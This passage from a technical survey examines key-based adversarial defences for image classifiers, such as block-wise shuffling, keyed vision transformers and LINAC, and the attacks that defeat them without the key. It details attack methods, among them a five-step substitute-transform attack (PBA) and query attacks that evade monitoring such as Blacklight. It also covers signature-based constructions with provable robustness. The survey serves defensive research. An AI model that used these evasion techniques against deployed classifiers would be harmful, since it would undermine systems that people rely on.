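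With one key, clean accuracy fell from 80.15 to 71.98 per cent. MaungMaung and colleagues then ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on the public network and transferred the images to the keyed one, whose accuracy fell to 64.74 per cent. Accuracy was higher, at 70.65 per cent, when the attacker used a substitute with a guessed key, because that key made the substitute a worse model of the target than the public network was.

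They also tested a version with five keys that picks one at random for each picture. The attacker prepared one, three or five embeddings and averaged the gradients over them, which gave success rates of 8.46, 10.93 and 14.77 per cent respectively. The increase shows no sign of levelling off, and a determined attacker could easily train more than five embeddings, but the tests stopped there.

### A separate key for every ImageNet model

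A company that wants a different key on every device needs many accurate networks. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) describes fine-tuning a copy of a public vision transformer for each key, using block-wise shuffling. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 86.6 million weights, took 900 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or 60 processor-hours per key. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to some of the matrices, trained 1.4 million weights in about 20 processor-hours.

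The attacker in these tests knows the public network, the training data and the defence, but not the key. The attacker runs AutoAttack at 4/255 on either the public network or a substitute fine-tuned with another key, and the table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Fine-tuning, block size | Clean | Attack made on public network | Attack made on substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 4 × 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
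| Full, 16 × 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA, 4 × 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA, 8 × 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA, 16 × 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, failed badly with 16 × 16 blocks. Fooling one keyed copy was enough to fool almost any other, which separate keys should prevent. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not let the patch embedding adapt fully to the key. A difference in rank supports this explanation. Shuffling the 768 values in a 16 × 16 colour patch changes the embedding by a matrix whose rank is normally in the hundreds, while the LoRA correction had rank 16. The network probably had to learn to cope with scrambled patches in general, so copies with different keys ended up similar.

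Full fine-tuning did much better, but the tests do not show how much of this is due to the key. AutoAttack is designed to break the network it runs on, not to produce perturbations that transfer to other networks. The comparison also lacks a transformer fine-tuned separately without a key. In Taran and colleagues' experiments, an undefended counterpart trained separately resisted transferred images about as well as the keyed networks did.

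### Changing the key without retraining

Replacing a key can be almost free. Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, apply the key directly to a finished network. Write the values of a patch as a row $x$, the patch embedding as $E$ and the secret shuffle as a permutation matrix $K$. The user sends the shuffled patch $xK^{T}$, and the network's owner replaces $E$ by $KE$. The shuffles cancel:

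$$(xK^{T})(KE) = x(K^{T}K)E = xE.$$

Changing the key therefore only requires reordering the rows of one matrix. The aim is to let a cloud server find objects in encrypted pictures without decrypting them. In one test, a detector's average precision fell only from 51.4 to 50.1, a drop that Sueyoshi and colleagues attribute to JPEG compression. When they encrypted the pictures but not the network, average precision fell to 0.04. They did not test adversarial attacks.

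This method would give no protection against adversarial perturbations, because the shuffles cancel and every keyed copy gives the same outputs as the original network. A perturbation that fools the original therefore fools every copy. With 16 × 16 blocks, any resistance in MaungMaung and colleagues' transformers must come from how fine-tuning changed the weights, not from the shuffle itself.

The key is also hard to keep secret if the original network is public, as it was in these experiments. A server that has both $E$ and $KE$ can recover the permutation by matching their rows.

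### Random ensembles of encrypted transformers

Separate keys do not stop an attacker who queries the target itself. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) showed this in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* by running all of AutoAttack on keyed transformers. AutoAttack includes the query attack Square as well as gradient attacks, for which the attacker had the model but not the key. The results are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

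| Model | Clean | APGD (gradient attack) | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed transformer | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Four keyed transformers, all used | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Four keyed transformers, random selection | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |

A single keyed transformer kept nearly all its accuracy under the gradient attack but almost none under the Square attack. Its decisions were as easy to change as those of the undefended network, and the key only made the gradient less useful to an attacker. Averaging the outputs of four transformers barely helped.

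Iijima and colleagues therefore added randomness to the system's output. The system encrypts each picture with four keys, runs all four transformers, and averages three or four of their outputs, chosen at random. The Square attack improves a perturbation by checking whether each change lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, so random variation in the outputs can mislead it. Accuracy rose to 76.50 per cent, and a fifth transformer raised it further.

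An obvious countermeasure is to send the same picture several times and average the answers. There are only five ways to choose three or four transformers out of four, so the average should soon settle. Iijima and colleagues do not mention testing this, so their result shows that random answers disrupt standard Square, but not how many extra queries an attacker who expects the randomness would need.

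Iijima and colleagues report better clean and robust accuracy than the leading models on RobustBench. MaungMaung and colleagues call such comparisons unfair, because adversarially trained networks use no secret key. The random ensemble needs four times the computation of one transformer, and replacing all its keys requires fine-tuning all four transformers.

### Prime rounding under a secret key

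*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a key to detect attacks. The method scales each colour value to a whole number up to $10^k$ and rounds it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each value determines whether to round up or down. With $k = 2$, the value 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it is rounded to 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the picture's nearest neighbours in two collections, one of rounded pictures and one of the network's internal descriptions of pictures. It reports an attack if the two sets of neighbours differ in an unusual way.

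The classifier never receives the rounded picture, so it does not need retraining when the key changes. The detector would need newly rounded reference pictures and probably a new adjustment. Kaul and colleagues tested a wide range of attacks, including some designed to account for the detector, and report consistently strong detection. They also prove, under several assumptions, that adversarial images create a mismatch between the two collections.

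The secret bits may contribute little to this. In Kaul and colleagues' example, $k = 4$, the largest gap between neighbouring primes below 10,000 is 36. A secret bit can therefore change a colour value by at most 0.0036, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker who guesses every bit wrong still knows the rounded picture almost exactly.

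## Attacks that succeed without the key

Keyed defences can have too many possible keys to try them all. AprilPyone and Kiya gave the key space of block-wise shuffling as $n!$ for a block of $n$ values, or about 203 bits for a 4 × 4 colour block. But an attacker only needs the classifier to return a wrong label, and can achieve that without finding the key.

### A harmful direction is enough

The loss of the complete system is $F(x) = L(f(t_K(x)), y)$, where $t_K$ is the transform with key $K$ and $f$ is the trained classifier. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises this loss by about $\langle \nabla F(x), \delta\rangle$. With an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the largest possible increase is $\varepsilon\|\nabla F(x)\|_1$, and the attacker must move every colour value in the right direction to reach it.

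An attacker without the key will get some of the directions wrong. Suppose they get a share $p$ right, and their mistakes are as common among the important values as among the unimportant ones. The loss then rises by about

$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla F(x)\|_1.$$

An attacker who gets 60 per cent of the directions right achieves a fifth of the full effect. A budget of 8/255 then has the same effect as 1.6/255 would for an attacker who has the key. That can be enough, since FGSM at 1/255 cut an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy from 58 to 23 per cent in Dziugaite and colleagues' tests. Guessing the directions at random would typically achieve only about 2 per cent of the full effect on a CIFAR-10 picture.

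Some perturbations pass through the transform unchanged, whatever the key. If an attacker adds the same amount to all 48 values of a 4 × 4 block, shuffling those values doesn't change the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 picture has 64 such blocks, and the attacker can brighten or darken each by the full L∞ budget.

The number of keys is also a poor guide to how hard the right one is to find. In AprilPyone and Kiya's scheme, bit flipping and FFX encryption both select half of 48 positions, so an attacker has equally many selections to search. Yet their step-by-step key search worked far better against flipping than against FFX. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), which uses similar transforms to stop unauthorised people from using a network, reports that FFX was the easier of the two to search. It explains that FFX makes the encrypted values almost useless to the network,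 which then relies on the unencrypted positions. A guessed key that gets more of these positions right raises the accuracy, which guides the search.

An attacker can also treat the key as random and prepare for many possible keys at once. Kaul and colleagues test their prime-rounding detector against an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits. This attacker considers a set $\mathcal M$ of ways in which the defender might have drawn the $D$ bits, each with its own probability $p_m$ of a 1:

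$$p(b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\prod_{j=1}^{D}\mathrm{Bernoulli}(b_j;\,p_m).$$

An attacker who doesn't know the key can look for a perturbation that works on average over the distribution of keys. With one bit per colour value, a CIFAR-10 image would have a 3,072-bit key, but that length doesn't hinder the attack because the perturbation only needs to work for most keys.

An attacker can find a harmful direction without the key in three main ways. In the third, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), the attacker trains a substitute for the secret transform.

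| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | similar training data, or a public network for the same task | the key, the target's weights and its answers |
| Query attack | the target's answers, computed with the correct key | the key, the weights and the training data |
| PBA | the target's trained weights and labelled images | the key and the target's answers |

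### Transfer from networks without the key

A keyed defence is supposed to stop perturbations made on other networks from transferring to it, and there is some evidence that it does. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites work by Tanaka and colleagues in which different shuffling keys reduced transfer between networks of the same design. MaungMaung and colleagues attacked their fully fine-tuned ImageNet transformers through a substitute with a guessed key, and the transformers kept 80.67 to 82.17 per cent accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5.

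The result depends heavily on which surrogate and which attack the tester chooses. Rusu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 4 × 4 block-wise shuffling and attacked it through three surrogates built without knowledge of the shuffling. The table gives the keyed network's accuracy in per cent. The combined figures count an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of AutoAttack, both forms of PGD and Square.

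| Surrogate | AutoAttack, L∞ | PGD, L∞ | Multi-targeted PGD, L∞ | Combined, L∞ | Combined, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.78 | 69.17 | 78.87 | 60.65 | 90.41 |
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 69.09 | 39.05 | 56.49 | 30.61 | 85.29 |
| Adversarially trained for L2 | 73.86 | 31.19 | 27.72 | 21.17 | 69.00 |

The best surrogate was a network adversarially trained for L2 perturbations. Anyone could download both adversarially trained networks, so the attacker didn't have to train anything. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations for adversarially trained networks shift to low frequencies, which may partly explain the success of these surrogates. A slowly varying perturbation is almost constant within a 4 × 4 block, so shuffling the values within the block hardly changes the perturbation, at least if it affects all three colours alike.

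AutoAttack was a poor choice for transfer attacks because it is not designed for them. With the best surrogate, it left accuracy at 73.86 per cent, while multi-targeted PGD reduced it to 27.72 per cent. MaungMaung and colleagues used only AutoAttack for their transfer tests, so their accuracy figures of around 80 per cent may well be too high. Only a new test could show by how much, because their networks and dataset were different.

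Choosing a good transfer attack is difficult. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) compared 23 transfer attacks against 11 defences, including Google's commercial image-recognition service. It found that earlier comparisons had reached misleading conclusions because they used unfair settings. DI, an early method that randomly resizes the picture while computing gradients, outperformed all the similar methods that followed it. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and removes it with an image-generating model, was vulnerable to transfer attacks despite its high reputation against attackers with full access. Surviving one or two transfer attacks is therefore weak evidence that a keyed defence is secure.

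### Queries to the live system

Every answer from a live keyed system already includes the effect of the correct key. An attacker who can submit pictures and read the scores can estimate the slope of $F$ directly. One method draws random directions $v_1,\dots,v_m$, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and shifts the picture slightly both ways along each:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x+hv_i)-F(x-hv_i)}{2h}\,v_i.$$

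The defender computes $t_K$ on every query, so the attacker never has to. SPSA works this way, as do NATTACK, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations, and Square, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

AprilPyone and Kiya's main tests of block-wise shuffling excluded such attacks because the attacker could query the model only with a wrong key. They later dropped this restriction in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), where they ran all three attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rates in per cent.

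| Network | Clean accuracy | SPSA | NATTACK | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.45 | 100.00 | 99.64 | 99.19 |
| Block-wise shuffling, 4 × 4 | 91.84 | 99.71 | 99.90 | 98.86 |
| Shuffling of the whole picture | 65.16 | 99.70 | 99.40 | 98.80 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80 | 33.47 | 40.06 | 33.50 |
| Nine keyed networks with voting | 95.56 | 8.90 | 1.73 | 0.82 |

The two single-key defences gave practically no protection. With 2,000 queries per picture, the Square attack succeeded about equally often against both, even though shuffling the whole picture, as Taran and colleagues proposed, uses a key of at least 8,769 bits on CIFAR-10, over forty times as long as the key for 4 × 4 blocks. Fast adversarial training, a form of adversarial training that takes less compute and uses no secret, stopped around two thirds of the attacks.

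The voting system in the last row appears much stronger mainly because it misleads the attacker. All nine networks vote on the label, but users see scores from only one of them, the public front end. When all nine networks used 2 × 2 blocks, SPSA succeeded on 58.33 per cent of images. Changing only the front end to 16 × 16 blocks cut this to 8.90 per cent, because the attacker was refining perturbations against scores from a network that differed from the other eight and had only one vote in nine.

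An attacker who notices this can ignore the scores and use only the labels, which reflect the whole vote. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test a label-only attack on this system. Such attacks usually need more queries, because a label changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes.

Randomising the outputs also hinders attackers. Iijima and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. With four keyed transformers, accuracy under Square at 4/255 was 7.37 per cent when the system used a fixed average of their outputs and 67.01 per cent when it averaged a random selection of three or four. Neither test included an attacker who repeats each query to average out the randomness.

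Defenders of any classifier, keyed or not, can also try to distort the scores without adding randomness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) changes the gradient information that the scores reveal. It reports that four attack methods succeeded less often on two datasets, with no loss of clean accuracy and about 15 per cent more computing time per picture. It also reports protection against attacks adapted to the defence. The defence is designed for attacks that use scores, so the paper does not establish what an attacker could do with the labels alone.

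Some systems instead monitor queries for signs of an attack. Blacklight computes short fingerprints of incoming pictures and raises an alarm when too many are nearly alike, because most query attacks submit long series of similar pictures. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a label-only attack that varies its queries enough to avoid matching fingerprints. Blacklight detected all but one of the competing attacks every time and that one 95 per cent of the time, but the new attack evaded it. The new attack also had the highest success rate on adversarially trained networks. It has no published results on keyed networks, but a key does not make its queries easier to detect.

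### Training a substitute for the secret transform

An attacker may have a copy of the classifier's trained weights but no access to the live system. BPDA, the standard attack on filters without a useful derivative, does not work here because it has to run the real transform forwards, which requires the key. Rusu and colleagues devised PBA for this situation. The classifier was trained on transformed images, so its weights contain information about the kind of input it is meant to receive, and PBA relies on this information.

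The attack has five steps:

1. Freeze the weights $\hat\theta$ of the stolen classifier.
2. Put a small trainable network $h_\psi$ in front of it, in place of the unknown transform. Its output must have the format that the classifier expects.
3. Train only $h_\psi$ on ordinary labelled images, until the combination classifies them correctly.
4. Compute perturbations for this combination with PGD or any other attack.
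5. Submit the perturbed pictures to the real system, which transforms them with the secret key.

The third step solves

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the training data. In words, the attacker looks for the substitute that makes the frozen classifier work as well as possible. The attacker never needs to see a transformed picture or an answer from the real system, since the labels of the training images say whether the substitute is doing its job.

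Block-wise shuffling is an easy target for this method because it applies the same linear map to the 48 values of every block. Rusu and colleagues therefore used a single linear layer as the substitute and initialised it to the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. Such a layer needs at most $48 \times 48 = 2{,}304$ weights. One setting of these weights reproduces the secret shuffle exactly, but others may work almost as well for the attacker.

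An attacker without the key can train a linear layer instead of searching for the secret permutation. Trying permutations one by one is hopeless, because a wrong guess gives little guidance. A linear layer can mix the values in any proportion, so gradient descent can improve all its weights a little at a time. The attacker also has plenty of data, because the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures contain 3.2 million blocks that all went through the same shuffle.

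PBA reduced the keyed network's accuracy to 0.00 per cent at both the L∞ budget of 8/255 and the L2 budget of 0.5. Transfer attacks through the best surrogate had left accuracy at 21.17 and 69.00 per cent, respectively. For the same block size, AprilPyone and Kiya had reported that PGD with a wrong key succeeded on only 3.30 per cent of images. Almost all of the apparent robustness came from testing the defence with attacks that used the wrong transform.

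Rusu and colleagues did not test bit flipping or FFX encryption. Flipping replaces $v$ with $255 - v$ at certain positions, which a linear layer can reproduce if it can also add a constant to each value. Reproducing FFX would require something more flexible than a linear layer, because its lookup table maps neighbouring values to unrelated numbers.

No published test applies PBA to the later keyed vision transformers either. Iijima and colleagues write that, apart from query attacks, attacks do not break keyed defences unless the keys leak, although PBA had appeared two years earlier. Their test with leaked keys suggests what a good substitute could achieve. Against four keyed transformers, a gradient attack at 8/255 left 98.22 per cent accuracy when the attacker had none of the keys, 95.65 per cent with one, 27.86 per cent with two and 0.26 per cent with all four. An attacker with the weights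 might not need a leak, because a well-trained substitute can take the place of a key in such an attack.

### LINAC: a key that changes how a network encodes each picture

Rusu and colleagues also proposed Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), a keyed defence that is much harder to imitate. It fits a small neural network to each incoming picture. This network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The trained network is an approximate copy of the picture and is called an implicit neural representation.

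For a picture $x$, LINAC adjusts the small network's weights $\phi$ to reduce the error over all pixel positions $\mathbf p$:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{\mathbf p}\big\|\Phi_\phi(\mathbf p) - x(\mathbf p)\big\|_2^2.$$

The network has five hidden layers with 256 units each. LINAC stops training it after ten passes through the pixels, before the copy is accurate. At every pixel, it then records the activity of the 256 units in the middle layer instead of the network's output. This turns a CIFAR-10 picture with three numbers per pixel into a grid with 256 numbers per pixel, and the classifier learns to recognise these grids.

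The key is a 64-bit number that seeds the random number generator. It determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which training visits the pixels. The network starts from the same weights for every picture, so a given unit tends to play a similar role in each, which lets the classifier learn. With a different seed, the units take on different roles.

The LINAC classifier reached 93.08 per cent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Rusu and colleagues then tested 100,000 random keys on 100 pictures each. The mean accuracy was about 30 per cent and the best was 57 per cent. Much of the best keys' lead over the mean may be luck, because the best result among so many small tests would be about 50 per cent even if every wrong key had a true accuracy of 30 per cent.

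This trial covered a negligible share of the $2^{64}$ possible keys, so it was very unlikely to find the right one. It tested whether many wrong keys work nearly as well, and apparently they do not. A step-by-step search does not help either, because changing one bit of the seed gives entirely different starting weights.

The researchers next attacked LINAC through 23 surrogates and then with PBA. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that remained after all four attack methods together.

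| How the attacker computed the perturbations | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Ten LINAC networks with guessed keys | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Network adversarially trained for L∞ | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Ten networks trained on LINAC's approximate copies, with BPDA | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| Network adversarially trained for L2 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All 23 surrogates together | 37.04 | 68.41 |
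| PBA | 35.32 | 61.23 |

Imitating LINAC with guessed keys was one of the least effective attacks against it, while attacks using a public network without LINAC did far more damage. Tests like those of MaungMaung and colleagues, which used a substitute with a guessed key as the adaptive attack, may therefore have missed stronger attacks that seemed less well informed.

For PBA, the substitute was a single convolutional layer that turned each pixel's three colour values into 256 numbers. With this layer, the frozen classifier reached 95.35 per cent accuracy on clean test pictures, more than with the real transform. PGD could reduce the accuracy of this combination to zero. The classifier is therefore not robust, and any protection LINAC gives must come from the transform and the secret seed.

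PBA completely defeated block-wise shuffling, but only some PBA perturbations worked on the real LINAC system. The next table gives both defences' accuracy under PBA, in per cent.

| Attack computed on the substitute | Shuffling, L∞ | LINAC, L∞ | Shuffling, L2 | LINAC, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.18 | 68.34 | 0.02 | 73.10 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 0.00 | 46.75 | 0.00 | 67.85 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 44.05 | 0.02 | 66.93 |
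| Square | 0.00 | 48.59 | 6.13 | 74.70 |
| Combined | 0.00 | 35.32 | 0.00 | 61.23 |

Rusu and colleagues used the same 64-bit number as the key for both defences, so key length cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on whether a simple substitute can imitate the transform. One linear layer can reproduce a shuffle exactly, but one convolutional layer cannot reproduce 320 training steps of a small network. The convolutional substitute learned a different mapping to the classifier's input, with smoother borders between classes, so a perturbation that crosses one of those borders may not cross the real one.

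### How much LINAC's results are worth

The 35.32 and 61.23 per cent figures are upper limits on LINAC's robust accuracy. Rusu and colleagues state that they do not claim the classifier is robust, only that LINAC hinders attacks. They report results for PBA and the 23 surrogates separately, and counting only the pictures that survived both would give a figure no higher than either, and probably lower. A substitute with several layers might also imitate LINAC better than their single layer did.

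Some of the protection comes from lost detail rather than the key. Reducing the number of passes through the pixels from ten to five raised accuracy under transferred PGD at the L∞ budget from 44.06 to 49.01 per cent, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.08 to 85.74 per cent. With fifty passes, clean accuracy was 95.87 per cent and accuracy under the attack was 35.90 per cent. Setting the quality of JPEG compression involves a similar trade-off. At the L2 budget, however, more passes raised accuracy both with and without the attack.

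The largest gap in the tests is the lack of a live query attack on LINAC. Rusu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not get answers under the correct key, so the Square results above come from surrogates and substitutes. LINAC always gives the same answer to the same picture, so it has no randomness to disturb an attacker's estimates. Since query attacks beat both kinds of shuffling nearly every time, LINAC should not count as secure in a system that outsiders can query until somebody has tested it against them.

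LINAC also roughly doubles the computation needed for training and use. Encoding one CIFAR-10 picture takes 10,240 backward passes through the small network, one for each of 1,024 pixels in each of ten rounds. This requires as much computation as running the large classifier, a WideResNet-70-16. With the same settings, a 224 × 224 picture would need 49 times as many passes, and Rusu and colleagues left larger pictures to future work.

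Peng and colleagues' adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 93.27 per cent in Iijima and colleagues' list, about the same as LINAC's. At the L∞ budget, its accuracy is about 71 per cent against an attacker who knows everything, while LINAC's is at most half that against an attacker who lacks the key.

No later attack on LINAC seems to have been published, but this is weak evidence of its strength because few researchers seem to have tried to attack it. Rusu and colleagues released the code, the trained weights and the key, so others could measure how robust LINAC is when the attacker knows the key. They report no such test of the final version themselves.

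### When the weights are hidden too

PBA needs the trained weights, which Taran and colleagues assume are hidden. They claim that their keyed transforms prevent attackers from building "bypass systems". Under their assumption, that claim is fair for PBA, and Rusu and colleagues' results do not refute it.

The defence depends mostly on the assumption that the classifiers' weights stay secret. The Geneva transform flips the signs of 256 cosine coefficients per classifier, so a substitute transform would need only 256 trainable numbers to be able to represent the key, far fewer than for block-wise shuffling. If the weights leaked, PBA would probably work well against each classifier, though nobody seems to have tried it.

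Weights are also harder to keep secret than a key. A key fits in a few dozen bytes and can stay in protected hardware, but a modern classifier's weights take up hundreds of megabytes, and the device needs them for every picture. MaungMaung and colleagues want to put keyed classifiers on phones and in cars, where an owner can take the device apart. AprilPyone and Kiya accept that attackers may steal a model when its owner shares it, so they gave their own attacker the weights.

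*SpanKey* (2026) makes the same concession about a related kind of system, a network meant to be useful only to people with a secret matrix. It acknowledges that an attacker who has the weights and some labelled data can feasibly bypass the protection without the matrix. It also assumes a limit on queries, because unlimited queries could let an attacker estimate the secret, and it offers no cryptographic guarantee of confidentiality.

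If the weights are hidden but an attacker can query the system, they can still use all the query attacks, and can train a surrogate on its answers for transfer attacks. If the system gives outsiders no answers, only ordinary transfer attacks remain. Rusu and colleagues' attack with the network adversarially trained for L2 was of this kind, since it used neither the targets' weights nor their answers. At the L∞ budget, it left 21.17 per cent accuracy for block-wise shuffling and 39.20 per cent for LINAC. At the L2 budget, it left 69.00 and 71.92 per cent respectively.

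Even these figures do not show how much of the remaining accuracy came from the key, because hidden weights also protect an ordinary classifier from direct gradient attacks. In Taran and colleagues' experiments, an undefended twin resisted transferred images about as well as the keyed networks. Rusu and colleagues did not run their transfer attacks against an undefended classifier whose weights were hidden from the attacker.

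## Defences based on computational hardness

Rusu and colleagues broke block-wise shuffling without finding its key, so a long key does not guarantee security. Besides choosing a long key, cryptographers define exactly what an attacker has to achieve, and prove that anyone who achieves it could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. A few theorists have written such proofs for classifiers. These proofs mostly concern artificial learning tasks, but they show what a guarantee requires and where none is possible.

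### What a cryptographic guarantee contains

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a short string, the signature, for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the two match. The guarantee has three parts:

- **A game.** The attacker receives the verification key, may request signatures on chosen messages, and wins by producing a valid signature for a new message.
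- **A bounded attacker.** The guarantee covers every algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the key length $n$, including algorithms nobody has invented yet. Their chance of winning must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.
- **A reduction.** A proof turns any successful attacker into a method for solving a hard problem, such as inverting a one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces a given output.

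Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define a similar game for classifiers:

1. The defender draws training examples from a distribution $D$ and trains a classifier $h$.
2. The defender draws a fresh example $(x, y)$ and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query $h$ and draw more examples from $D$, and then returns an input $x'$.

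The classifier may answer with a special symbol $\star$, which means that it suspects tampering. An attacker who changes the input wins if

$$d(x,x') \le b, \qquad h(x') \ne y, \qquad h(x') \ne \star,$$

where $d$ counts the positions that differ and $b$ is the budget. An attacker who returns $x$ unchanged wins whenever $h(x) \neq y$, and a false alarm counts as a wrong answer. A classifier therefore can't do well by rejecting everything.

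The adversarial risk is the highest probability with which any permitted attacker can win. A classifier is computationally robust with risk $R$ if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most $R + \mathrm{negl}(n)$, where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is negligible. The experiments in earlier sections measured how often particular attacks win, which gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk.

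Keyed image defences supply some parts of such a guarantee:

| Part | Digital signatures | Keyed image defences |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | a valid signature on a new message | a wrong label within a perturbation budget |
| Limit on the attacker | computing time | knowledge: no key and, in some papers, no weights or no answers under the right key |
| Evidence | a proof that covers every efficient attacker | success rates of selected attacks |
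| Hard problem | for example, inverting a one-way function | none |

The main weakness of these key-based defences is that breaking them has not been shown to require solving a hard computational problem. Taran and colleagues required the key to have at least as much entropy as the image, but this only rules out guessing the key. AprilPyone and Kiya's FFX variant uses a real cipher but leaves half the values in each block unencrypted. An attacker might fool the network by changing those values without breaking the cipher, so the classifier could be insecure even if the cipher is secure.

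Unlike in cryptography, a longer key does not help. A longer seed for LINAC, for instance, would not slow PBA, because PBA never searches for the seed.

Garg and colleagues' game also lets the attacker query the classifier. If the game is adapted to an L∞ budget, block-wise shuffling is already broken under its rules, because the Square attack defeated that defence using only the system's answers to queries.

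### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues then construct a classifier that provably withstands every efficient attacker, although harmful perturbations exist. They start from any classifier $h$ that small changes can fool, and attach two things to each input $x$: a signature $\sigma$ of $x$, and the verification key $vk$ written in an error-correcting code. The code adds enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the key even if an attacker changes some of its bits. The new classifier is

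$$h_n(x, \sigma, [vk]) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under the decoded key,}\\ \star & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a picture has four pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and $h$ calls it "bright" if at least three are white. The picture 1101 is bright, but changing its first pixel gives 0101, which $h$ calls "dark". Let the signature of 1101 be 110 and the verification key 01. The code writes each bit of the key nine times, and the decoder takes a majority vote in each group:

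$$\underbrace{1101}_{\text{picture}}\;\;\underbrace{110}_{\text{signature}}\;\;\underbrace{000000000\;111111111}_{\text{encoded key}}$$

An attacker who may change four of these 25 bits has the following options:

| Attack | Bits changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one pixel and keep the signature | 1 | $\star$, if 110 is not valid for 0101 |
| Change only the signature | 1 to 3 | $\star$, or still "bright" |
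| Replace the key with one whose signing key the attacker knows | at least 5 | over budget |
| Change one pixel and forge its signature | 1 to 4 | "dark", so the attacker wins |

The last attack shows that an adversarial perturbation exists within the budget. In this toy version, the attacker can find it by trying all eight possible signatures. With signatures of several hundred bits, trying them all is infeasible, and because the scheme is secure, there is no efficient alternative.

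In the general theorem, $\alpha$ is the error of $h$ on clean inputs, $n$ the length of the encoded key, $\rho$ the share of errors that the code can correct, and $\ell(n)$ the length of the signature. Against efficient attackers with a budget of $\rho n$,

$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le \alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge signatures. If such an attacker can fool $h$ with $b$ changes, they can fool the new classifier at least as often with $b + \ell(n)$ changes.

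The proof is a reduction, and the keyed defences have no proof of this kind. If an efficient attacker won noticeably more often than $\alpha$, a forger could use it to forge signatures. The forger has the signer sign a random picture $x$ and gives the result to the attacker, who returns $x'$ with a signature $\sigma'$. When the attacker wins, it has stayed within the budget, so the decoder still recovers the original key. The classifier has also not answered $\star$, so $\sigma'$ is valid for $x'$. If $x'$ differs from $x$, this is a forgery. Otherwise, the attacker won only because $h$ was already wrong about $x$, which happens with probability $\alpha$.

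The theorem requires signatures whose length grows as a power of $\log n$. Garg and colleagues obtain them from exponentially hard one-way functions, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The theorem also requires a code that corrects a constant fraction of errors.

Unlike the keyed image defences, Garg and colleagues' classifier contains no secret. Every input includes the verification key, and anyone may know how the classifier works. Only the signing key is secret, and whoever produced the input holds it, so the construction satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle.

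Garg and colleagues also give a construction that always returns one of two labels, for uses such as self-driving cars, where a classifier cannot answer $\star$ to every suspicious road sign. Inputs of class 1 carry $n$ copies of a valid signature, and inputs of class 0 carry $n$ copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker must damage all $n$ copies, which exceeds the attacker's budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker must forge a signature. Efficient attackers therefore have only a negligible chance of success, while an unbounded attacker can turn every 0 into a 1 and make the classifier wrong half the time. The construction only works for tasks in which the signature itself reveals the label.

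### Why ordinary photographs do not qualify

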